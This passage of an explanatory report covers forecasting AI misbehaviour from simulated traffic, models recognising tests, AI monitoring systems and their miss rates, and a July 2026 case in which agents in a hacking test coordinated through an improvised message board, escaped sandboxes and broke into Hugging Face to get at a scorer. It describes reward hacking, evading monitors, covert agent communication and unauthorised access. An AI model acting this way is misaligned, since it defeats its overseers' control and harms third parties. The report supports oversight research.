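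OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.4 was much less accurate. It put calculator hacking at 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate roughly tripled.

The error could have come from the prompts, if people used GPT-5.4 differently from GPT-5.2, or from the simulation, if it failed to reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these, the researchers also ran GPT-5.4 on people's real conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the mix of prompts were then the same as in real use, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulation. The researchers measured the effect of the prompts by switching between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 conversations while holding everything else fixed.

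The error in the calculator hacking forecast came mainly from the simulation, as did most of the largest errors. If the simulation had reproduced real conditions perfectly, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the software used for real ChatGPT traffic, and say they have since fixed this. Their explanation is plausible, and a software difference is easier to fix than a change in how people use the model, but only new forecasts can confirm the explanation.

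A developer can run part of this check before release by simulating the current model on its own traffic and comparing the results with the real rates, which are already available. A large gap in some category would be a reason to distrust the new model's forecast there, although the two models' errors may differ.

Errors of this size can also cause an audit to miss a new behaviour. Suppose calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4. The study drew on about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations, and a simulation of that size would have contained only three or four cases at the forecast rate. The audit is assumed to find behaviours that appear at least ten times, so it could well have missed this one.

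Changes in the prompts were a smaller but not negligible problem. In the median category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week under a single model than between successive models. Some of that variation may be due to OpenAI changing its standing instructions to the models. The researchers sampled conversations from long periods, and now think that using only the most recent ones might have worked better.

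### Whether models can tell a test from real use

The researchers ran GPT-5.2 on real conversations, simulated ones and six groups of conventional tests, and measured evaluation awareness in three ways. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified each full record as a test or real use. One monitor flagged statements in the model's reasoning that it was being tested for alignment. Another flagged metagaming, defined as any reasoning about how the model is being overseen or graded.

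| Source | Labelled as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against the developers) | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four tests of ability | 98.9–100% | 0% | 0.84–29.1% |

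Most tests were easy to recognise from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". In most of the real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests, people were trying out what the model could do or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model can recognise a test without acting on it. GPT-5.2 labelled 99.9% of the records from a school mathematics competition as tests, but metagaming occurred in only 1.5% of them. Knowing that a question comes from an exam doesn't make the answer easier to calculate. Alignment tests are more vulnerable, because a model can do well by behaving better than usual. Monitors rated the influence of metagaming on the model's decisions at 50.5 out of 100 in the scheming tests and 72.7 in the reward-hacking tests, compared with 0.08 in real conversations. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming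 matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

A clean result on a conventional alignment test, including a scenario stress test, is therefore weaker evidence than the number of runs suggests. A bad result is still useful evidence, since a model that misbehaves when it can tell it is being watched may well misbehave when it isn't.

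*Deployment Awareness* argues that evaluation awareness is less dangerous than it seems. If a model recognises most tests but not all, and misbehaves only when it believes it is in real use, its misbehaviour would show up in the tests it failed to recognise. That is reassuring if the model misses a fair number of tests. At GPT-5.2's recognition rate of 99.99%, however, the model would have mistaken only about one of the 10,000 runs in the scheming tests for real use.

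The figures also vary a lot between tests. More than half the scheming runs came from one test, on sabotaging a safety evaluation, and the model mentioned being tested in 43.7% of that test's runs. In eight of the 15 scheming tests, the model never mentioned being tested. The figures also don't apply to all conventional tests, because OpenAI takes many of its own, including Challenging Prompts, from real traffic.

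The simulated conversations passed under favourable conditions, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations with people, so the earlier replies were in its own style. In an actual forecast, the new model continues conversations written partly by its predecessor and might detect the difference in style.

### Simulating an agent's tools

An agent is much harder to simulate than a chatbot. It may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files, websites and services that have changed since the original conversation. Connecting an unreleased model to the live systems would solve that, but the model could then cause the damage the test is meant to forecast.

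OpenAI's solution is to have another AI model write the tool's responses. Williams and colleagues tried this on about 120,000 tasks from their own staff's use of the coding agent Codex. They gave the simulating model four aids:

- the original conversation, so that a repeated command gets the original result, including any temporary failure;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can safely run commands;
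- a searchable collection of earlier tool calls and their results;
- access to network services for reading only.

To test the realism of the simulations, GPT-5.4 was shown a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the four aids and 49.5% of the time with all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

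GPT-5.4 also wrote the tool responses, so a different or stronger judge might find flaws that it missed. Even a realistic simulation may not forecast accurately. When the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own Codex traffic, the misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones. They also made forecasts for GPT-5.5, which looked more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the study does not compare those forecasts with what GPT-5.5 did after release, which is the most important check for agents.

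The aids also help least with behaviour nobody foresaw, which early warning most needs to catch. Williams and colleagues note that the original conversation becomes less useful when the new model takes a very different path from the old one. An agent doing something unforeseen is likely to take such a path. Replaying one task at a time is also a poor way to reproduce AISI's July test, where later agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

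### Using public conversations

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Its creators offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 to people who agreed to have their chats published. For each of three models, the researchers regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. Forecasts from WildChat were right about which of two models would do better in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

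Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended this to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a very rare one. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a similar rate to real use, even though the conversations were by then about two years old. An outside auditor might therefore have been able to find the behaviour without private data.

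It is weakest on agents' work. In the six categories most closely related to that work, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. Most of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. In Sheahan and Carroll's paper, hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it was about three times as large.

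Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 judging whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also had published results from Anthropic's testing program Petri, the two rankings put 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order. This is surprising, because Petri uses invented high-stakes scenarios and WildChat is mostly everyday chat. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday behaviour may predict behaviour when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as making things up or following instructions badly. They don't know which is right. If the second is, the agreement is weak evidence about rare, serious misbehaviour. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. Repeating the test with o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI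 model, so this doesn't resolve the concern about bias.

### The limits of the evidence

OpenAI built the method, ran the study and supplied the data and the grader. The failed first hypothesis and the corrections suggest honest reporting, but outsiders can't repeat the main analysis without the private conversations. Other companies could run the same study on their own traffic. Until one does, it is unclear how much the results depend on OpenAI's models and users.

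Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it also hides the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half the cases of some behaviour in both the simulation and real use, the forecast will look accurate even though both measured rates are half the true ones. The grader also relies on the model's reasoning to detect several categories of behaviour. For example, it can identify a fabricated fact because the model indicated in its reasoning that the claim was false. This may become harder, as OpenAI reports that misbehaviour is harder for a monitor to detect in GPT-6 Astra than in GPT-5.6 Sol.

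The simulation also stops after one reply. This may matter little for the rates, since Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in early experiments with longer exchanges. It could matter more for discovering new behaviours. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a method that finds unknown misbehaviour from how users respond, and a simulated conversation that ends with the model's reply includes no user response.

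OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and it recommends continuing with red-teaming for rare but severe failures. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) accordingly lists deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial auditing.

The sample leaves out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, software that connects to the models directly, and everyone who has not allowed OpenAI to use their data. All the forecasts also concern successive versions of one chatbot, which people kept using in much the same way. Williams and colleagues warn that the results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. When a company adds a new tool, the first conversations showing how people use it will come from the model's earliest users, which is one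 reason to release a model in stages.

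## Monitoring of models in training and in use

Monitoring checks what a model does during training and after release. It gives less warning than a forecast because the behaviour has usually happened at least once before anyone hears of it. How much warning remains depends on what the company records, how quickly it checks the records and whether anyone can stop the model.

### What a monitoring system records

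The user's messages and the model's replies cover most of what happens with a chatbot. An agent also acts on files, websites and other computers, so a company needs more kinds of records to monitor it.

| Record | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | What the user asked for and what the model answered | An agent's final answer may leave out what it did along the way |
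| Tool calls and their results | Commands, changed files, sent messages | A harmful step can look routine by itself |
| Written reasoning | Why the model took a step, and what it plans next | It may be incomplete or inaccurate |
| Internal activations | Patterns associated with, say, deception, even if the text never mentions it | Harmless behaviour can produce the same patterns |
| Host and network logs | What the computer did, whatever the model wrote about it | They rarely show the instruction or plan behind an action |

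Host and network logs, which come from ordinary computer security, exposed AISI's agents in July 2026, when data left through Tor. Most unwanted behaviour leaves no such trace. The trade outlet ExecutiveGov reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop thought logs of networks, devices and user accounts could miss changes in a model's behaviour, unauthorised actions by agents, and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the model reads). They wanted records of the model's reasoning as well. In an abstract that NIST (2026) published, Kyriakos Lambros of the AI-security company Zenity similarly argues that existing incident-response plans still apply to AI, but that the signs of trouble have moved into the model's reasoning.

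### From a flag to a stopped run

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system from the first check to the decision to stop:

1. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) that it generates.
2. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power at each stage. The investigators examine tool actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
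3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces the activity.
4. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under the last rule, doubt about whether the model misbehaved is enough to stop a run. The rule is practical only if alerts that staff can't clear in half an hour are rare, because each one interrupts research even when it is a false alarm.

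The two half-hours add up to an hour, counted from when the system surfaces the activity, not from when the model acted. That is much faster than in AISI's July test, where the behaviour went undetected for three days, but still slow compared with an agent that can send a file in seconds. The 30-minute alert is also a target, and OpenAI's description gives no sensitivity or false-alarm rate for the system.

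It is often unclear who is allowed to stop an AI system. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on three workshops that NIST held in 2025 and its review of 87 papers. One workshop participant asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Others said that organisations often had no plan for what to do after detecting an anomaly.

### Live or delayed, everything or a sample

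A check before each action can prevent even the first harmful act, but it slows every action, and each false alarm blocks legitimate work. A review after the task can't prevent harm during that task, but it covers the whole sequence, including later steps that reveal the purpose of earlier ones. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents worked after the fact. SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that a faster version could eventually check actions before the agent takes them.

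A company must also choose what share of sessions to review. Suppose it reviews a random 1%. If a behaviour occurs in 300 sessions, there is a 95% chance that the sample includes at least one of them. If it occurs in a single session, the chance is 1%. Sampling can therefore give early warning of a recurring fault with little reviewing, but it is unlikely to catch a single severe act.

Until the summer of 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, rather than sampling at random. This work was staff use of its most advanced models and the largest training runs. Some training and other use involving tools went unmonitored. A company that monitors this way learns nothing about the work it leaves out, and it may be wrong about where the risk lies. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations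 that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools inside the company, and at the September launch it added all tool use by outside customers.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Running the checks in stages keeps this cost down, because only the cheapest check has to read every token. The system therefore depends on that check to recognise problems, including kinds its designers had not seen before.

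### How well AI monitors recognise misbehaviour

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 language models as monitors, 12 proprietary and 10 openly available, on 3,010 examples. These form 1,505 pairs, each with one bad and one harmless response to the same task. There are three kinds of misbehaviour:

- **Safety and permission violations (1,172 examples).** These are harmful answers to dangerous questions and code with security flaws. The code comes from the research that first demonstrated emergent misalignment.
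- **Sycophancy and bias (962 examples).** A model abandons a correct answer because the request contains a misleading hint, such as an expert's supposed opinion. The researchers kept only cases in which the same model had answered correctly without the hint.
- **Specification gaming (876 examples).** A model exploits a loophole to appear successful without doing the real task. The researchers created the opportunity, for instance by telling the model that the system would trust its own report of whether the tests had passed.

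The miss rate (100% minus sensitivity) ranged from below 10% to about 70%. Openly available models generally missed more. Monitors that missed less tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates.

Yang and colleagues also varied the instructions. Some asked only for a verdict, while others required the monitor to quote evidence for it. The results for four of the monitors were:

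| Monitor | Missed, verdict only | False alarms, verdict only | Missed, with evidence | False alarms, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% | 32% | 25% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 41% | 13% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 36% | 7% | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 39% | 20% | 36% |

Requiring the four monitors to quote evidence made them all miss less, but it raised the false-alarm rates of three by 12 to 22 percentage points. The fourth, Qwen3-14B, improved on both measures, so the trade-off does not always occur. Yang and colleagues suspect that a monitor looking for something to quote reads too much into suspicious wording.

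When asked only for a verdict, these four monitors missed between 24% and 49% of sycophancy, perhaps because the hint affects the whole answer and no single sentence reveals it. With specification gaming, the main problem was false alarms, at 47% to 65%.

A monitor that flags a third of harmless responses would be useless on real traffic, where bad responses are so rare that even a far lower false alarm rate produces more false alarms than true ones. But the benchmark probably makes the monitors look worse than they would be in practice. In the harmless gaming examples, the request offers the same opportunity for gaming as in the bad ones, but the model did not take it. Few ordinary requests are so suspicious. The labels for answers to dangerous questions come from which of two responses people preferred. The preferred response may still be harmful, so some of the false alarms could be correct.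 The researchers also mostly chose cheap models, because a monitor has to read a lot of text. A company's best model might do better at a higher price.

The most important result for emergent behaviour is that training a monitor on known misbehaviour can make it worse at catching other kinds. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, to act as a monitor. Training on flawed code cut its miss rate for flawed code from 59% to zero, with only 3% false alarms. But its miss rate for specification gaming in code, which it had not seen in training, rose from 49% to 86%. Training on all the known kinds of misbehaviour together, with 153,581 examples, still left that miss rate at 70%.

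The researchers repeated this with a model twice the size. After training on flawed code, the larger model missed 90% of the gaming, up from 43%, while its false alarm rate on the same tasks fell from 47% to 1%. It seems to have almost stopped flagging anything that did not resemble flawed code. A company that trains its monitor on past incidents may therefore make it less likely to notice new kinds of incident. Training on sycophancy had the opposite effect on the smaller model, which then caught nearly everything but wrongly flagged 64% to 93% of harmless responses.

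### Looking for behaviour that nobody has defined

Some methods don't need a definition of misbehaviour. They draw attention to something unusual and leave people to decide whether it matters.

One way to monitor models in use is clustering, in which a program groups similar conversations and describes each group, so that analysts can look for unexpected patterns without reading millions of conversations. Anthropic's Clio works this way. Rao and colleagues note that Clio can't determine what a user intended, that its findings may not apply to other AI systems, and that protecting users' privacy means giving up detail. It is also better suited to common patterns than rare ones, because 20 strange replies among a million conversations on different subjects may end up in 20 different groups.

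Another method is to compare current behaviour with a baseline. Suppose a model uses its web browser in 2% of 100,000 replies a day. Chance alone would usually keep the daily count between about 1,910 and 2,090. If a new version uses the browser 2,200 times in a day, developers can tell that something has changed without having predicted what. But calculator hacking, at the rate OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4, would add only 35 uses a day, well within normal variation. Developers could detect it by counting browser searches that contain only arithmetic, but they would first have to think of counting those.

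Baselines also shift even when the model stays the same, as ChatGPT's misbehaviour rates did from week to week. A threshold tight enough to catch a new fault may therefore trigger false alarms whenever people change how they use the product. Participants in NIST's workshops questioned whether organisations had established baselines at all.

Users can report things no developer imagined. However, Rao and colleagues cite warnings that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, and that many either don't know they can report a problem or find reporting too much trouble. Some harms are spread so thinly over thousands of people that no individual would notice them. Users are also unlikely to complain about flattery, and they can't report what an agent did out of their sight.

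### What a model's written reasoning adds

A model's written reasoning can show why it did something, for example whether a false statement was a mistake or a lie. It can also reveal a plan before the model carries it out, which gives a monitor earlier warning than a record of actions can.

OpenAI used 13 evaluations to measure how much monitors benefit from reading a model's reasoning. According to the blog Winsome Marketing, monitors that read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions, and longer reasoning generally helped. The blog objects that this assumes the written reasoning matches what the model is computing. But a monitor only needs the reasoning to contain a clue in enough of the bad cases, which is more likely when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its steps.

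It is uncertain whether this will last. Gizmodo notes that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues helped write a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile". In September 2026, OpenAI reported that the method had become less effective with GPT-6 Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation, which describes a "substantial decrease" from previous models and a significant drop from GPT-5.6 Sol at most response lengths. OpenAI's safety overview adds that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include anything incriminating.

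Outside testers have found gaps in developers' monitoring, and OpenAI reports that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to. OpenAI stresses that its evidence comes largely from tests that gave the model this instruction, and that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than Sol overall. It found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text, and suggests that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning.

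Less readable reasoning also makes favourable results harder to interpret. If the graders in OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks relied on the reasoning, Astra could have received fewer flags partly because its reasoning revealed less, rather than because it behaved better. Activation classifiers are a partial alternative because they read the model's internal activity and don't depend on what it writes. But the probes in the AI Security Institute's auditing game, which also read internal activity, reacted to harmless behaviour too.

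Some researchers worry more about future models than about Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that runs calculations through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more of the work before it writes anything. Several safety experts feared that other companies would copy and extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting organisation AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. The experts' fear is a prediction about competitors rather than a finding about Astra, but developers do face economic pressure. According to a paper that Rao and colleagues cite, they may have to accept slightly weaker or more expensive models to keep the reasoning readable, and a company that does so alone puts itself at a disadvantage.

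### Obstacles outside the developer's own systems

OpenAI can monitor its own training runs from end to end, but most organisations that use AI bought the model from someone else and see only part of the system. NIST's workshops and literature review report that developers don't know how customers use their models unless the customers tell them, and that customers can't inspect a model's internals. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and promises to business customers can also prevent sharing. Some employees use AI through personal accounts that their employer can't see.

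The records that do exist may be hard to combine. A system spread over many computers often keeps its logs in separate places, and communication delays make it impossible to capture every agent's state at the same moment. This makes it harder to spot collaboration like that between AISI's agents. Even complete logs don't include which answers were correct. Reliable labels often arrive late, cost too much or never come, so an organisation can't easily measure its monitor's sensitivity.

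Rao and colleagues also report concerns about cost, especially for long agent tasks, and about models that might behave differently when they recognise that someone is monitoring them. Openly released models are even harder to oversee, because no central organisation sees all their use and nobody can withdraw them. The timing of monitoring is also unsettled, and one participant asked whether "continuous" really means continuous.

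These findings come from expert opinions and published arguments, and do not measure how common or serious each obstacle is. The literature search ended in June 2025, before the agent incidents of 2026. The obstacles still explain why a developer's results with a well-funded internal monitor may not carry over to a hospital or government office that uses the same model.

### Estimating how many cases everyone missed

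The number of cases a company finds is a minimum for the true total. If two detectors look for the same behaviour, the overlap between their findings can give a rough estimate of that total. Biologists use this method to estimate fish populations, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

Suppose monitors find 60 confirmed cases in a month, users report 40, and 12 cases appear on both lists. The monitors caught 12 of the 40 cases that users reported, which suggests a sensitivity of 30%. If the 60 cases they found are 30% of the total, there were 200:

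total = found by monitors × reported by users ÷ found by both = 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200

The two lists contain 60 + 40 − 12 = 88 different cases, so 112 were missed. An overlap of 12 is small enough for chance to affect the estimate, and a common version of the formula gives a 95% range of roughly 120 to 265 cases in total.

The calculation assumes that monitors and users detect cases independently, so that users are no more or less likely to report a case the monitors catch than any other case. This is rarely true, because obvious cases are easy for both to spot. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Suppose another 300 cases looked normal to users and left no trace in any record that the monitors read. The counts would still be 60, 40 and 12, and the formula would still give 200, but the true total would be 500.

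The estimate can also be too high if the monitors cover only agents' tool use and users mostly report rude or false replies, because the two will then seldom find the same case. Matching the lists is also difficult, since a company that removes identifying details to protect privacy may not be able to tell that a report and an alarm concern the same conversation.

The method can be misleading, as OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents shows. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company claims that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others. The formula would then put the number of missed cases at zero, because the overlap equals the number of staff reports. But employees mostly notice blatant misbehaviour, which a monitor should also find easily, so the result is good evidence about blatant cases and weak evidence about subtle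 ones.

A random sample is the best second detector, because the selection doesn't depend on how obvious a case is. Reviewers would still have to recognise the behaviour, and they would see few cases. If 200 cases occurred in a month, a random 1% of the traffic would contain about two.

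## Cases in which warnings were missed or acted on

A monitor's alarm helps prevent harm only if someone acts on it. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times in the seven weeks before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Each time, the work that had produced those signs continued or soon restarted.

### Three warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes, closed environments meant to isolate each agent from the internet and from other agents. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents involved in the breach ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

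OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives the most detailed chronology. Its narrative begins on 8 May, but its table of events shows that agents left a first file in a shared store of software packages on 20 April. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left the first message meant for other agents, asking for a file it needed for its task. Other agents found notes like this one and added their own, turning the store into an improvised message board.

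| Date in 2026 | Signal | What people did | Distance from the start of the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and sees forbidden internet access | The agents' activity continues | 46 days before |
| 27 June | A security tool reports unusual network scanning | Responders trace it to ExploitGym and find the board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | 14 days before |
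| 5 July | The store has failed under the agents' traffic | Responders find that agents had taken control of it, repair it, and allow tests to resume on 7 July | 6 days before |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts off their access on 13 July | – |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach | OpenAI contacts it the next day, as a customer worried about its own data | 5 days after |
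| 19 July | A security tool reports unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | Staff begin stopping the tests | 8 days after |
| 20 July | Investigators find stolen Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI tells Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible | 9 days after |

On 27 June the technology and the first investigation both worked. The responders knew which test was causing the alert and that its agents were using a message board. They may have let the test continue because scanning a network is normal in a test of hacking skill, but a message board shared by agents that are supposed to be isolated is much harder to explain as part of the test.

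The warning of 5 July was more serious, and OpenAI treated it as a security incident. Staff took the store offline, rebuilt it, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. But according to the technical report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. One team had already seen the board in May, and responders had found it in June.

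As a result, OpenAI repaired the software without dealing with the agents' behaviour. The research model had been training while the earlier message board and internet access were available, and it could repeat what it had learned. Within two days of the repair, agents had reached the internet again, and they started a new board later the same day.

Stopping the June test would probably not have prevented the breach, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from runs that started after the repair. The more important decision was to restart the tests on 7 July with the same model and the same kind of task.

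Once the attack succeeded, there was little time to respond. The agents gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers less than 13 hours after first running their own code on one Hugging Face server. They eventually ran code on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories.

OpenAI discovered its own role in this partly by luck. The alert of 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's systems, and that attack had not contributed to the Hugging Face breach. Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert, and in the meantime the agents gained control of more of OpenAI's research infrastructure. While cleaning up, responders found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files and told Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation, and this overlap suggested that both companies were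 investigating the same incident. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone that day, the connection might have taken longer to find.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the main board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

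Only a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the board, but they were common enough for a random check to find. If there were 20,000 agents in total, a sample of about 50 would have had a 95% chance of including at least one that used the board, and with 90,000 agents the same chance would have required a sample of about 225. Each record can run to millions of words and fragments, so a person could not simply have read them all.

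The group organised quickly, with more than 50 agents posting within a few hours of the first message. One agent with a large computing budget became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced to it. The agents developed conventions for claiming a job and for putting a shared action on hold or vetoing it, but did not always follow them.

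Some agents with little budget left also volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own task but would give the group information. Others recruited volunteers, sometimes pressuring them. Wijk and colleagues saw no agent trying to benefit from the others' work while contributing nothing. They think the group reached some results that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even with much more time.

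The danger came from hundreds of agents combining their discoveries, which tests of single agents cannot show. A single agent asking a question on a board looks fairly harmless.

To find out why the agents joined the attack, the investigators had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive found in the reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
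|---|---|
| Learn how the test was scored, or reach the scoring program | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

The investigators classified the main motive as learning about the scoring in about 60% of cases and as finding solutions or earlier attempts in about 30%, but they had no time to check these classifications in detail.

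The agents sought information about the scoring because many of their tasks could not be solved honestly. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way. At OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. As in the AI Security Institute's July test, the developers had unintentionally created a stress test.

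The agents soon worked out the answers by an unintended route, but they expected the scoring program to reject answers obtained that way. The investigators understand that OpenAI did not check how answers were obtained. If so, the agents could have passed without attacking anyone, and they attacked Hugging Face because they misunderstood how the test worked.

Agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely stopped them. One refused to take part and another limited what it did. The agents were mainly trying to get past an automated scorer. According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

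### An outlier or a warning shot

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot".

The evidence from training supports the second view more strongly. After the incident, OpenAI searched its earlier training records and found that some of its models had already learned to communicate through improvised channels, even when they had no tool for it. In one of the research model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kind rose sharply. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems also became more common.

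Training had sometimes rewarded this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, which the interface did not allow. The agent bypassed the interface by taking control of the computer, and it received a reward for completing the task. An agent with that experience has some reason to treat such obstacles as part of the problem it has to solve.

These records contained a warning well before July, but people recognised it only once they knew what to look for. OpenAI had focused its monitoring of models' written reasoning on other work, mainly its staff's use of coding agents. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* states that the escaped model "was never being monitored". That can be true only of its reasoning, since ordinary security tools had raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July.

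### How independent the investigation was

METR and Redwood took no payment for the work, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate. OpenAI gave them substantial access for a voluntary investigation. It provided about 1,300 unredacted records of agents' activity and invited them back twice when the first sets of data proved incomplete. METR and Redwood estimate that the agents in the final set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

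OpenAI also controlled much of what the investigators could examine and publish. It set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records came from 7 July or later. It could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the investigation. Wijk and colleagues report that no redaction was important to their conclusions except where noted. They had six days on site and could not question the research model, to which OpenAI had restricted access.

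The investigators also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, to read most of the records. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in future, and they acknowledge that this affected their judgement about drafting and redactions. They still stand by their conclusions.

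The largest gap for early warning is that their agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and investigation. Nobody outside the company has therefore examined why the warning in May went no further, why the June test continued, or who approved the restart, and the only account of those decisions is OpenAI's. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations to also cover the root cause, including which training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

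### Would better monitoring have prevented it?

OpenAI claims that its new system for monitoring models' reasoning would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The system requires roughly 20% more computing for the work it covers, which is a small burden compared with an incident of this size.

The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI built the system after learning what had happened, and OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their task did not include confirming its claims.

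A bigger problem with the claim is that staff already had 14 days between the June alert and the breach, and the new system's extra day of warning would have come after that alert. More warning of the same kind would have helped only if staff had responded differently.

OpenAI's new rule of pausing any activity that staff cannot clear within 30 minutes may therefore help more than the new monitor. On 27 June responders had confirmed that the alert was real, so under this rule the test would have stopped if the alert had been serious enough to page them. Whether it would have been depends on how OpenAI ranks the severity of a message board, which it was still deciding when it published the report.

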